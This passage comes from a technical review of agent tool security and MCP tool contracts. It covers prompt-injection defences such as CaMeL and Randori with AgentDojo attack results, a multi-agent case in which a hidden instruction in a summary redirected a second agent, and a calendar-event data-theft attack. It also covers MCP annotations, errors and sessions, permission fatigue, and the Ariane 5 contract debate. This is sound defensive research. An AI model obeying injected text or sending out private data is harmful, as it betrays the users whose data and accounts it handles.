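| Model | Policies | Tasks completed, no attack | Successful attacks |
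|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | off | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2 | on | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | off | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | on | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

Both reruns come from people with a rival system and use different models and set-ups from DeepMind's, so they don't refute the 77%, but they do suggest that a developer shouldn't count on it. The policies block legitimate work whenever untrusted data has to reach a protected tool. For example, if the user asks the agent to make a payment described in a file, the agent can't do it under a policy that keeps file contents out of payments.

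The benchmark probably understates the value of the policies, which stopped only five of 622 attacks and cut the number of completed tasks by nearly half. Garby and colleagues found that 97 of the 144 pairings of a banking task with an attack require a tool call or file read that the plan would never include, so the fixed plan blocks those attacks without any policy. An attacker who knew how CaMeL works would instead target the arguments of calls that the plan does include.

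AgentDojo's attacks are also becoming too easy to resist. In a version that Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted for several cooperating agents, the attacks succeeded against an undefended GPT-4.1 in 36.1% of cases, but against GPT-5.5 in none of 949 cases. They warn that this doesn't mean GPT-5.5 is immune, because attackers who adapt to their target have succeeded against every frontier model in a large test.

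### Exceptions that come from the task

Garby and colleagues recover much of the lost work with declared exceptions. In their agent, Randori, the planning model can specify in the plan that a particular untrusted value may go to a protected tool. The model declares this exception before any real tool result arrives, so injected text can't influence the choice. If the user asked the agent to pay the bill in a file, the plan can allow the payment to use details from that file. Because the permission comes from the task, a request to summarise the same file would not include it.

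Randori completed 36 of 48 banking runs with GPT-5.2. Removing the exceptions lowered the number of completed runs from 36 to 30 with Qwen3.7-plus and from 31 to 26 with MiMo-v2.5. With exceptions allowed, 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded across all three models. In both, the user had told the agent to pay whatever a file specified, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Labels can't resolve such a case because the user did choose that file as the source. CaMeL's original evaluation had the same kind of failure.

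Garby and colleagues also found gaps in CaMeL's labelling. Suppose a program starts with a flag set to "yes" and changes it to "no" only if the user's balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips that line, so the interpreter never labels the flag as private, even though the flag reveals that the balance is high. They wrote Randori in a small language of their own and proved in Lean that its interpreter prevents such leaks. The proof doesn't cover what an observer could learn from whether a program finishes.

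A system must also preserve labels when one agent delegates work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. The coordinating agent copied an untrusted summary into its message to a second agent, whose planner treated the message as its user's request and followed an instruction hidden in the summary. They fixed this by changing the input contract between the agents to have two fields. One contains the instruction and must not depend on any tool result, and the other contains data that the receiving planner can't read. In their version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and none with the two fields.

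These tests used no data policies, so the performance losses come from separating planning from reading. On a second benchmark of professional tasks, CaMeL lowered success by 21.6 points on average across five models and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. The extra field lowered success by another 3.2 points on average.

Software can also check a complete plan in advance, as a compiler checks typestate. Nikolaou and colleagues translate the plan into a state machine and check every path through it before any tool runs. Suppose a security team's policy requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL alone would detect a missing approval only when it reached that step, perhaps after a long analysis. Their system finds the faulty path at the start and returns it to the planner, which can add the approval. The check approximates loops, so it sometimes rejects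 a safe plan.

None of this helps with injected text that never leads to a tool call, such as a false statement that ends up in a summary for the user. CaMeL also trusts the user's whole request, including any text pasted from a website. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) proposes filters for the request and the output, though a filter doesn't provide the same guarantee as a fixed plan.

### Haven: effects the description leaves out

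CaMeL's planner assumes that tool descriptions are accurate. Its interpreter controls what goes into a tool but can't monitor what the tool then does. A prototype from Brown University, described in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026), addresses this gap. The paper doesn't name the prototype, so this section calls it "Haven". The paper gives the example of a file-writing tool whose description states only that it writes content to a path. Its code also reports the tool's name and the size of the content to a metrics service. That may be harmless for an open-source project, but a company with secret code may not want any such report to leave its network.

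Haven first analyses the tool's code without running it. The analysis follows every path the code could take and lists the effects it finds, here writing a file and sending data over the network. This list, called a synopsis, goes to the user's side, where a policy engine compares it with the policy for the current task. If the policy forbids network traffic, the engine refuses the call, whatever the description claims. (The Model Context Protocol's annotations, by contrast, are a server's own statements about its tools.)

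The synopsis can show that the tool writes files but not which files, because the path arrives only with the call. A policy that allowed writing only in the project folder would therefore have to reject the tool. To avoid this, the developer wraps each effect in a small sandbox that receives the limits for that call and checks the path against them. A second analysis confirms that the developer has wrapped every effect and that the code can't alter the limits before they reach the sandbox. If the tool runs on someone else's server, the user also needs proof that the server is running the code that Haven analysed. Adam and colleagues say that standard security hardware can supply this proof.

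They tested Haven on a real tool server written in Rust. Each of three scenarios had an intended version and a version with an unwanted effect. The unwanted effects were a file written to the wrong folder, the hidden metrics, and a secret key published along with a project. They recorded sessions with two Claude Haiku models and replayed them under four kinds of protection.

| Protection | Intended versions allowed | Unwanted effects blocked |
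|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One sandbox with fixed rules | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Code analysis only | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Code analysis and sandboxes | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The table shows why Haven needs both halves, but six cases can't show how often it would interfere with ordinary work. The policies were also assumed to be correct, since the prototype received a suitable one for each request. Many tool servers are written in Python or JavaScript, where Adam and colleagues expect the analysis to be harder and to reject more safe tools.

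Haven is weakest when a tool's effect happens on another company's server. The prototype limits web access by domain, so it can't distinguish reading a social media post from publishing one. It would also have treated the PocketOS deletion like any other request to Railway.

Haven and CaMeL miss different problems. Haven could confirm that an email tool only sends email without catching a reminder addressed to the wrong person. CaMeL could verify the recipient, but the tool could still report undisclosed metrics about the message.

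### Who writes the policy and who answers the prompts

Both systems need someone to write their policies. CaMeL's developers list this as a limitation, along with the fatigue users feel when they are constantly asked for approval. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, is uneasy about any design that makes ordinary users think about security policies.

A recent experiment supports him. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested. Some participants approved each action themselves, some left approval to an automated reviewer, and others wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

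The people who wrote rules were the worst protected. Their rate of blocking unrequested actions was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of people who decided on each action, and 14.5 points lower than the automated reviewer's. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the agent acted. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, participants had approved 133 when asked. The three designs differed in several ways, so the rules may not have caused the difference. Still, unlike a general rule about deleting, a permission derived from the request can settle whether a particular deletion was part of the task.

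Fatigue also appears outside the laboratory. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants reported choosing "Always Allow" simply to get rid of prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't make the effect clear.

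Fewer permission prompts would help, and narrow tools need fewer. The refund tool doesn't need a prompt to check whether an order number is trustworthy, because the runtime supplies the number. A general assistant can't avoid every prompt that way, so its prompts have to help the user judge the action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that the information needed to do this may lie outside the action itself. CaMeL's labels already record some of it. For the reminder to Bob, the prompt could include the fact that the address came from the latest email and isn't on the user's trusted list, which is more useful than "Send this email?"

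## A shared contract: the Model Context Protocol

CaMeL's planner needs accurate tool descriptions, and a general assistant gets those from many companies. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) provides a single format for the descriptions and the calls that follow from them. Anthropic created MCP and donated it in 2025 to the Agentic AI Foundation, under the Linux Foundation, according to the project's blog index, *21 posts tagged mcp*. Developers use MCP mostly through ready-made libraries called SDKs. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million SDK downloads a month, though automated builds inflate such counts.

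In MCP, a server is a program that offers tools, and a client is the part of the runtime that communicates with it. The client requests the server's list of tools and passes it to the model. When the model chooses a tool, the client sends the call to the server and returns the result to the model. The standard covers these messages, but each tool's author decides what the tool guarantees.

### One tool, field by field

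The shop's refund tool could look like this in MCP:

```
{
  "name": "refund",
  "description": "Refunds the order attached to an open
     support case. One refund per case, at most 100 euros,
     and never more than the customer has paid.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "case_id":      { "type": "string" },
      "amount_cents": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1 }
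    },
    "required": ["case_id", "amount_cents"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  },
  "outputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "outcome": { "enum": ["done", "refused",
                   "failed_without_effect", "unknown"] },
      "refunded_cents": { "type": "integer" },
      "reason": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["outcome"]
  },
  "annotations": {
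    "readOnlyHint": false,
    "destructiveHint": true,
    "idempotentHint": true,
    "openWorldHint": true
  }
}
```

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a page of the final 2026-07-28 specification, defines these fields. The name should be unique, but only within one server, so an assistant connected to two shops' servers could have two tools called "refund". The specification recommends that the client add a prefix to tell them apart.

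Anything without its own field, here the preconditions and the spending limit, has to go in the description. The model reads the description, but no code checks a call against it unless the server's author writes that code. Lu and colleagues found that server authors often leave out preconditions.

The input schema now has a `case_id` field. In the original contract, the runtime tracked which case was open and filled in the order itself. An MCP server can't infer the case from earlier requests on the same connection, so every call must include it. A client written for this shop can hide `case_id` from the model and supply the value in code. A general-purpose client will have the model supply it, and the server must then check that the caller may act on that case, so the clause that was capability-bound is now only code-checked.

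The output schema is optional. If a tool has one, the server must return data that fits it, and the client should check that the data does. Here the schema lists the refund's four outcomes, so a client can handle each in code without interpreting a sentence.

### Why the annotations are only hints

The annotations describe a tool's behaviour with four true-or-false values. In a March 2026 blog post on what they can and can't do, Model Context Protocol (2026) gives the assumed values and an example of how a client might use each one:

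| Hint | Meaning when true | Assumed if missing | Possible use by a client |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool changes nothing | false | Skip the confirmation |
| destructiveHint | It may destroy data as well as add it | true | Show a warning |
| idempotentHint | Repeating the same call adds no effect | false | Retry after a failure |
| openWorldHint | It deals with outside parties | true | Distrust the output |

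The default for each hint is the worst case, in line with Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. But many servers ship without annotations, and clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults. MCP's demonstration server, meant as an example for developers, at one point had annotations on only 1 of its 18 tools.

The hints also fit some tools badly. According to the reference for the Model Context Protocol's C# library, the destructive hint is false if a tool makes only additive changes. A refund adds a payment and a ledger entry, so a developer who reads the definition literally could set the hint to false. A client might then skip the warning before sending money that nobody can get back. Sending an email raises the same problem. Both tools would be classified correctly under Atomix's criterion of whether anyone can undo the effect.

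Clients must treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, because nothing in the protocol verifies them. A server can mark a tool as read-only even if the tool deletes files. During the original review, MCP's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use a flag it can't trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, wanted clients to ignore annotations from untrusted servers entirely. The final specification calls all annotations hints and lets each client decide how much weight to give them.

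Falsely labeling a tool "read-only" is riskier than falsely labeling it "destructive", because the first can remove a confirmation prompt while the second can only add one. A cautious client could therefore accept warnings from any server but let only trusted servers turn off a check. The reference for one of the Model Context Protocol's libraries is stricter and advises against basing any decision about tool use on an untrusted server's annotations. Even a trusted server's labels can be wrong, since an honest developer can mislabel a tool, like the email tool in the Atomix tests.

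In practice, most clients treat a server as trusted once the user installs it. When the March post appeared, no client showed annotations in its approval prompts or let users filter tools by them. The closest feature in production was the read-only mode of GitHub's server, which about 17% of the server's users had turned on.

Even accurate annotations would describe only one tool at a time. Willison has named three capabilities that together allow data theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Researchers have demonstrated the attack with a malicious calendar event, a calendar server and a tool that runs code on the user's machine. MCP makes such combinations easy to assemble because users add servers from different makers to one session. Several proposals would add annotations for these capabilities. The March post suggests that if an annotation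 is useful only when it is true, enforcement belongs in the runtime or the authorisation layer, and the proposed annotations may fail that test.

### Errors the model can read

MCP has two kinds of error. A protocol error means that the server broke down or the request was faulty, for instance because it named a tool that doesn't exist. A tool error means that the request was well formed but the tool couldn't carry it out, perhaps because a travel date was in the past or a payment service failed.

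Clients should pass tool errors to the model so that it can correct itself, but they needn't pass on protocol errors. *Errors*, part of the manual for the Model Context Protocol's TypeScript library, defines a protocol error as a response "the model never sees".

The older Model Context Protocol text listed "invalid arguments" as protocol errors and "invalid input data" as tool errors, so a refund of 0 cents could be either. A later proposal made every failed check on a tool's arguments a tool error, so that the model gets the kind of explanation that helped in Ray and Goyal's text games.

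A call to a nonexistent tool remained a protocol error. In February 2026, kaigritun (2026) reported that the TypeScript library returned a tool error instead, and proposed a correction. The library's behaviour broke the specification but was arguably more useful, because a model that had invented a tool name could receive the message that no such tool existed. Under the specification, the model receives that message only if the client passes it on.

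The July 2026 version added another field that a client can misread. Every result now has a `resultType`, and Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) defines the value "complete" as a request that completed successfully. Yet the specification's example of a tool error, a rejected departure date, has the type "complete" and an error flag set to true. "Complete" therefore describes the exchange of messages rather than the tool's outcome, and a client that reads only that field will treat a refused refund as paid.

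If the reply never arrives, the client has no result type or error flag to read, and its own timer runs out. The specification assigns no code to such local timeouts. It specifies only that SDKs should make them impossible to mistake for an error from the server. Each SDK therefore chooses its own form for the one signal that should stop an agent from paying twice.

### The end of sessions

Until July 2026, a client began with a handshake, and the server could issue a session identifier that later requests had to repeat. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) records the removal of both. Each request now states its protocol version and the client's capabilities, so any copy of a server can answer it. The maintainers made the change mainly because companies wanted to run many copies of a server without a shared store of sessions. Under the new contract, a call can no longer depend on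 a hidden history, so whatever the server needs to know must be in the request or in the server's own records.

A server may show different tools to callers with different authorisation, but its tool list must not change as a side effect of earlier requests on the connection. Concordat's method of revealing the cancel tool only after the customer confirms therefore has to be implemented in the client. A server can enforce the same order of actions by listing the tool but refusing calls to it until it has a record of the confirmation.

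When state has to last beyond one call, the server returns an explicit handle for it. In the specification's example, `create_basket` returns the identifier `bsk_a1b2c3`, and the model includes it in every call to `add_item`. In the July release announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026) reports that this works better than hidden session state because the model can see the handle and use it across tools, though the post gives no measurements. A model can still pick the wrong handle, as GPT-5.6 Luna did with idempotency keys. The specification's guidance treats a handle as "a name, not a capability", so a server with logins should check on every call that the caller may use the basket.

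The guidance also recommends stating a handle's lifetime in the tool's description and returning a tool error once it has expired, so that the model can create a new one. This is good advice for a shopping basket, but if the handle expires while a payment is in progress, the model can't tell from the expiry whether the money went out, and it could pay twice by starting again.

Under the optional Tasks extension, a server can answer a call for a long job with a task handle, which the client uses to check on the job, supply input or cancel it. The server decides which calls become tasks. According to Model Context Protocol's post on the release candidate, the command for listing all tasks was removed because a server without sessions can't safely work out whose tasks to list. A client that loses the handle therefore has no standard way to find the job again, so clients should save the handle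 somewhere durable as soon as it arrives.

Ordinary calls lost some protection in the same version. Previously, a client could resume a broken reply stream and collect the messages it had missed. Now a broken stream loses the request, and the client must send it again as a new request with a new identifier. Resending a search is harmless, but resending a refund is a retry in exactly the situation that Mansoor and colleagues built their wrapper for. Because the identifier has to change, it can't serve as an idempotency key, so the tool's author has to put a key among the arguments, as `case_id` is here.

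### "Delete 3 files?"

A tool sometimes needs an answer from the user before it can continue. Servers used to send the question over a connection that both sides kept open. In the new version, the server ends the first call with the question, and the client makes the call again with the answer. For a tool that deletes files, the exchange runs as follows:

1. The client sends a call to delete files a, b and c.
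2. The server deletes nothing. It returns a result of type "input_required" with the question "Delete 3 files?" and a string called `requestState`, in which it can store whatever it needs to continue.
3. The client puts the question to the user.
4. The client repeats the original call under a new identifier, adding the answer and the unchanged string.
5. The server checks both and deletes the files.

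The question comes from the post on the release candidate. The final text changed the format and renamed "inputRequired" to "input_required". Clients must treat an unknown result type as invalid, so a server that copied the post's format would fail the first time it asked a question.

In the post's example, the string in step 2 is ordinary text in a common encoding, which decodes to a step number and the file names a, b and c. A compromised client could replace "c" with the name of another file and return the altered string along with the user's yes. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) therefore requires servers to treat the string as if an attacker controlled it. If the string influences what the server does, the server must protect it cryptographically and reject any altered copy.

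The final text also recommends that the string include the user's identity, a short expiry time and a digest of the original call's main arguments. The digest ties the approval to one call, much as Agenra's permits do. A client can still present a valid string twice before it expires, so a server that must act only once has to keep its own record of which strings have been used.

None of this proves that a person answered, because the client supplies the response. A badly built client could answer yes to every question, as the `--yes` flag does in Railway's command-line program. A server also must not send the question to a client that hasn't declared support for it, and it is then safest to refuse a deletion. Still, some servers can now ask where they couldn't before. Inian Parameshwaran of Supabase, a database company, says in the release announcement that its server will be able to ask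 the user to confirm the cost of a new project or a query that would delete data.

### Richer schemas and lists that expire

Tool schemas may now use the full 2020-12 version of JSON Schema, which includes alternatives and conditions. The refund tool could accept either an amount or the word "full", but not both, or require a photo whenever the stated reason is damage. Such rules previously had to go in the description. The schema still can't express that a refund must not exceed what the customer paid, because the order total isn't part of the call. Weaker models may also have more trouble with elaborate schemas, since some of them handled nested arguments badly in the tests by Liu, Tan and colleagues.

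A schema can refer to definitions at a web address, but SDKs must not fetch these automatically. An SDK that can't resolve such a reference should reject the schema instead of accepting any input.

Lists of tools now come with a lifetime in milliseconds and a scope, either public or private. The lifetime in the specification's example is 300,000, or five minutes. If a client fetches the shop's list at 12:00 and the shop lowers its refund limit to 50 euros at 12:01, the model may plan with the old limit until 12:05, so the server must apply the new limit itself and explain any refusal. The scope matters when the list depends on the caller's permissions, because an intermediary that shares a cached list would show one user's tools to another.

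Requests sent over the web must also repeat the tool's name in a header. A company's gateway can then block a dangerous tool by name for every client whose requests pass through it, without reading the rest of the message.

### A failure signal that changed its number

An MCP server can also offer resources, which are files or other data that a client reads by address. If a resource didn't exist, the specification used to recommend the error code -32002. The July version requires -32602. Take a client that keeps notes and contains this rule:

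```
if error.code == -32002:
    create_note()        # there is no such note yet
else:
    stop_and_report()
```

An updated server returns error code -32602 for the missing note, so the client reports a fault and never creates a note. Neither program has a bug under the protocol version it was written for.

*Standardize Resource Not Found Error Code* (Alexander, 2026) proposed the change and advised clients to accept both numbers during the transition. But if the notes client simply added the new number, it would create a new note whenever its own request was malformed, because code -32602 means "invalid params" and also covers unknown tools and requests that lack required metadata. Servers should include the missing address in the error's data, and a carefully written client checks that this address matches the one it requested.

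Alexander expected little disruption because clients could never rely on the old code. The proposal's survey of ten official SDKs shows why:

| Code for a missing resource | SDKs |
|---|---|
| -32002, as recommended | C#, Rust, Java, Go, PHP |
| -32602 | TypeScript |
| -32603 | Kotlin |
| 0 | Python |
| Left to the server's author | Ruby, Swift |

Only half followed the recommendation, so the notes client already failed with servers built on the Python library. The new rule also forbids servers from returning an empty list for a missing resource, because an empty list could also mean that the resource exists but is empty.

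Another error code nearly caused a more dangerous mix-up. A Rust library documented on Docs.rs assigned -32001 to requests whose headers don't match their contents. Its manual warned that this would break clients that recognised the number as a timeout. A mismatch means that the server refused the request, while a timeout leaves the outcome unknown. The final specification moved the mismatch to -32020 and reserved a range of codes for the standard's own use. Under the specification, receivers should not assume a meaning for older codes, with few exceptions.

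### Deprecation and conformance

The July version came with rules for future changes. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Feature Lifecycle and Deprecation Policy*, every feature of the specification is active, deprecated or removed. A deprecated feature stays in the specification for at least twelve months after the release that first marks it as deprecated, and the maintainers must document how to migrate from it or state that no migration is needed. They may shorten this period to ninety days if the feature poses an active security risk that has no other remedy. The main SDKs must mark deprecated features in their code and should warn developers who use them.

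One of the features deprecated in July 2026 lets servers write to the client's log. Its twelve-month deprecation period ends on 28 July 2027, and it can't be removed until the next release after that. The roadmap updated in November includes a planned release on 30 March 2027 and another every six months from then on (Model Context Protocol, 2026), so the earliest likely removal date is autumn 2027.

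Tests are meant to keep the SDKs consistent with the specification. According to another Model Context Protocol proposal, each SDK's maintainers translate the English specification into code, and supposedly compliant SDKs sometimes behave differently. A change that affects observable behaviour now can't become final until it has a test scenario and the reference implementation passes it. A separate file must link each "must" and "should" in the change to a check, or give a reason for leaving it out. An SDK must pass all the tests to reach the top tier and 80% to reach the second. The Ruby library, which had left the missing-resource code to each author, has since reached the top tier.

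These tests check messages, so a server can pass them all and still pay a refund twice. The deprecation policy likewise covers the protocol, not the tools. Each request includes the MCP version it uses, but a tool definition has no version field, and a client can't specify that it expects last month's version of `refund`. A company can also change its underlying service without changing the schema, as Railway did when it changed `volumeDelete` to delete after 48 hours. A client can detect a changed field or description by storing each tool definition and comparing it with the next one it fetches, but it can't detect a change in what the tool does this way. An article from the Agentic AI Foundation describes a missing lifecycle as the most common fault in long-running MCP systems, based on one practitioner's experience.

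### What the tool's author still has to write

Most of the refund contract's clauses have at best a partial place in MCP:

| Clause | Place in MCP | What the author must add |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the input | Input schema | Nothing |
| Effects | Description and hints | A full list of them |
| Preconditions | Description | Checks in the server |
| Permissions | Login and authorisation | The 100-euro limit |
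| Postcondition | None | The whole clause |
| Outcomes | Error flag | Names for the four outcomes |
| Idempotency | One hint | Its scope and duration |
| Verifier | None | A second, read-only tool |

The idempotency hint is a single true-or-false value. It can't express that the refund is safe to repeat within one support case, or how long the server keeps records of earlier calls. If the server discards its records after a day, a retry on the second day issues a second refund, even though the hint was true when the client read it.

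The hint also covers only retries with identical arguments, whereas the specification describes tool errors, including failures of an underlying service, as feedback that lets a model retry "with adjusted parameters". Suppose the payment service times out after paying 50 euros, and the server reports a tool error. If the model then tries 49 euros, the hint doesn't cover that call. The shop avoids a second refund only because its server allows one per case. For any tool that moves money, the server should therefore state in the error whether the model may call again and whether it must keep the same arguments.

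The largest gap is evidence that a call succeeded. An output schema guarantees that a reply contains "done" or one of the alternatives, but it can't guarantee that the server paid the refund. The author can supply a second, read-only tool, such as `get_refund`, to verify the payment. Nothing in MCP connects the two tools, so a general-purpose client won't call `get_refund` on its own after a timeout. Unless the developer writes a client that makes this check, the author has to put the instruction in the description of `refund`, and the model has to follow it.

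## Before or after: does the contract have to come first?

Much of the evidence for execution contracts comes from clauses added to finished systems. Reddy and colleagues put their four checks in front of tools that already worked, Gym's maintainers separated the two endings six years after the toolkit appeared, and Railway made API deletions reversible only after PocketOS had lost its data. These cases support the claim that a contract helps, but they can't settle whether it helps more when developers write it before they build anything, because nobody knows how the same systems would have fared with the same clauses from the start.

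### What developers gain by writing first

Writing the contract first lets developers build and test each side separately, as with the refund tool's stub and scripted caller. It also exposes assumptions while developers can still change them by editing a few words. Exposing them early matters more when a coding agent writes the software, because the agent fills any gap in its instructions with its own decisions. One practitioner interviewed for *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026) described the agent as "making a decision even if I don't".

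*Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) suggests finding such gaps by giving the specification to two engineers, or two models, and comparing how their programs behave. Suppose the refund contract said only "refunds of up to 100 euros". One engineer might apply the limit to each refund and the other to each order. Testing both programs with two 60-euro refunds on one order would reveal the difference before either program handled real money.

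Some clauses, such as one that relies on idempotency keys, also need support from the tool. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that if the payment service keeps no record of past requests, the caller can't make up for that by saving its own copy. A shop that writes this clause before choosing a payment provider can pick one that accepts keys, rather than risk having to switch providers later.

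Preconditions are much easier to add late, since ordinary code can test them before the call. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) notes that developers who build the agent and its tools together declare each operation's properties as they go. Developers of a runtime that controls its own adapters (the code that translates between the agent and each tool) can do something similar by attaching the properties tool by tool.

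### What they learn by waiting

The case against writing first is that people discover what they need by using the system. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, studied developers who write a specification and then have a coding agent build from it. They interviewed 21 practitioners and analysed Reddit discussions and 266 active public repositories. Drafting a specification helped some practitioners work out what they wanted, but their intentions kept developing as they built. Similarly, the need for a rule like the shop's 5-euro return fee might only come up when the first customer sends something back.

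Early contracts also go stale, which one Reddit post called "spec rot". In the repositories, 81.5% of specification files had a single recorded commit, partly because OpenSpec, the most common tool in the sample, saves each change as a new file and then archives it. In the student projects that *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) examined, only 12% of specifications changed after work on the code had started, and only 39% of the added lines came from commits that pointed to a specification. An out-of-date contract is a particular problem for a model, which may plan from it on every run.

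How quickly a contract goes out of date depends on what it contains. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that 77.6% of the specifications contained implementation detail, such as class names and file paths. They think this detail may help agents but makes a specification go out of date sooner. By contrast, a clause that limits refunds to 100 euros should still apply after a complete rewrite of the refund tool.

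Writing a specification also takes time. Most of the practitioners skipped it for small tasks and bug fixes, and one maker of a specification tool thought the consequences of failure should determine how rigorous to be.

Finally, some clauses compensate for a weakness that the next model may not have, as verification did in Wang's tests. But even a better model would need durable state, because no model can supply a record that the runtime has lost.

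### The Ariane 5 dispute

Engineers argued over much of this in the 1990s, after the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up on 4 June 1996. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to software reused from Ariane 4:

1. A routine in the navigation unit kept calculating the "horizontal bias", a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity. The result was useful only before lift-off. On Ariane 4 the routine ran on into the flight so that crews could restart an interrupted countdown quickly, and the Ariane 5 team kept it although the new rocket didn't need it.
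2. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. The number grew too large for the 16-bit integer that the software tried to convert it into, which caused an error.
3. The specification required the unit to shut down after any such error. The backup unit ran the same software and had stopped a moment earlier for the same reason.
4. The active unit sent diagnostic data, and the main computer read it as flight data. It swivelled the nozzles to correct a deviation that hadn't occurred, and the rocket broke apart.

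The developers had known that such conversions could fail, and they protected four of the seven variables they found to be at risk. They left the other three unprotected, including the horizontal bias, because they wanted to keep the computer's workload under 80% and had reasoned that these values would stay within safe limits.

Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, called this a reuse error. In their view, the routine should have stated its limit in the code as a precondition, as Meyer's programming language Eiffel allows:

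```
horizontal_bias <= Maximum_bias
```

They thought this would "probably" have prevented the crash, and gave three ways it could have done so. The check might have failed during testing. It might also have caught the error in flight, although they conceded that the team would probably have switched it off to save computing time. They placed most hope in the review, because a competent team would have compared every call with the routine's precondition and noticed that Ariane 5 didn't meet it.

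Garlington (1997), in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*, found too little evidence for that "probably". Garlington, who developed flight-control software, listed what the review needed to succeed. The original developers had to write the precondition correctly. The reviewers had to have the right expertise, read the code, examine this condition properly among many others, and know what values the new flight would produce. Garlington gives no probabilities, but if these five conditions were independent and equally likely, each would need a probability of at least about 87% for the review to succeed more often than not (0.87⁵ ≈ 0.5).

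The proposed precondition is itself faulty, which supports the point about writing it correctly:

- It checks an integer, but the error occurred while the software was converting the value to an integer, so the check would have come too late.
- It has no lower bound. A value of −40,000 would pass and still not fit into 16 bits.
- It leaves `Maximum_bias` undefined. If the software scales values so that 25 becomes 32,767, the largest 16-bit number, then the limit is 25. A developer who set it to 32,767 would let 26 through, and the conversion would fail.

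The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's findings partly support each side. The unit's specification didn't mention the limit, and the Board concluded that declaring it would have helped to reveal any mismatch with the new rocket's flight path, which is close to Jézéquel and Meyer's claim. But the project's partners had also agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's requirements. A reviewer needed both the largest value the routine accepted and the largest value the flight would produce, and the precondition would have supplied only the first.

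An in-flight check would probably not have saved the rocket, even if the team had left it on. The violated precondition would have raised an error, and the specification required the unit to shut down after an error, which is what happened anyway. The specification lacked a clause defining a safe response to failure. The Board recommended that such units keep sending their best estimates instead of stopping.

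Testing was a more reliable way to find the fault. The Board and Garlington both say that a ground test with simulated Ariane 5 flight data would have exposed it. The full-flight simulations missed it because software stand-ins had replaced both navigation units. Like the refund tool's stub, a stand-in can't reveal a limit that nobody declared.

The dispute later narrowed. Robert Dewar, an advocate of Ada, the language the failed code was written in, was not convinced by the case for Eiffel but thought everyone could agree that clear interface requirements were valuable. Jézéquel, replying to Garlington on the same page of comments, wrote that contracts were neither sufficient nor strictly necessary, and that the essential step was to check a component's specification before reusing it. Another commenter, the software engineer Wes Groleau, preferred "might have" to "probably would have",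 and his wording fits the evidence better.

Groleau also described the order of work that the Board's advice implies, which is to take the requirements, design and build the solution, and then document any restrictions that follow from the design. The 16-bit limit was such a restriction, and nobody could have written it into a contract before somebody had decided how to store the number. The clause had to exist before Ariane 5 reused the routine, about ten years after the code was written, but not before the code itself. Similarly, a tool that ordinary scripts have used for years needs its contract before a model starts calling it.

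### A behaviour contract before the agent

Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, presents a method that starts from the contract. It covers a whole decision by an agent, such as whether to publish a customer's product review, and has five parts:

b = (C, I, A, V, G)

- C is the context: who is asking, and what evidence the agent must have.
- I is the input, meaning the request or event that starts the task.
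- A is the set of acceptable outcomes, which can include declining to decide or passing the case to a person.
- V is the verdict, a procedure that grades a run as pass, fail or indeterminate.
- G sets limits on time, cost, tokens and tool calls, along with absolute prohibitions.

The work then proceeds as follows:

1. The person responsible for the decision and an engineer draft the contract as numbered rules.
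2. They write scenarios for the rules, covering normal cases, borderline cases, failures and attacks. In one, the service that supplies the moderation policy is down and the customer presses for a best guess. The agent should leave the review unpublished, explain why, and send it to a person.
3. Before anyone approves the contract, the team examines real records to see whether the data can support it. If a required source is missing, the contract's owner must find another, narrow the contract, or add a rule that the agent abstains.
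4. Developers build the agent and run it on the scenarios against stand-ins for the real tools.
5. After release, the team compares every run with the contract. A failure may lead to a fix in the agent, a new scenario or a change to the contract itself.

Step 3 partly addresses the argument for waiting, because the contract remains a draft until it has been tested on real data. Step 5 allows later changes, but only with the contract owner's approval.

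The grading is strict because a model can succeed once and fail the next time. Each case is usually run three to five times and counts as passed only if every run passes. An agent with a 95% chance of success on each independent run has about a 77% chance (0.95⁵) of passing five in a row. Safety rules require every case to pass. To count as a success, a run must pass both checks in code and grading by a model.

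Song executed only one test, and it involved no language model. A small program divides a demand for electricity between two data centres, once in a common coding style and once according to the contract:

| Demand | Centre A can supply | Centre B can supply | Ordinary version | Contract version |
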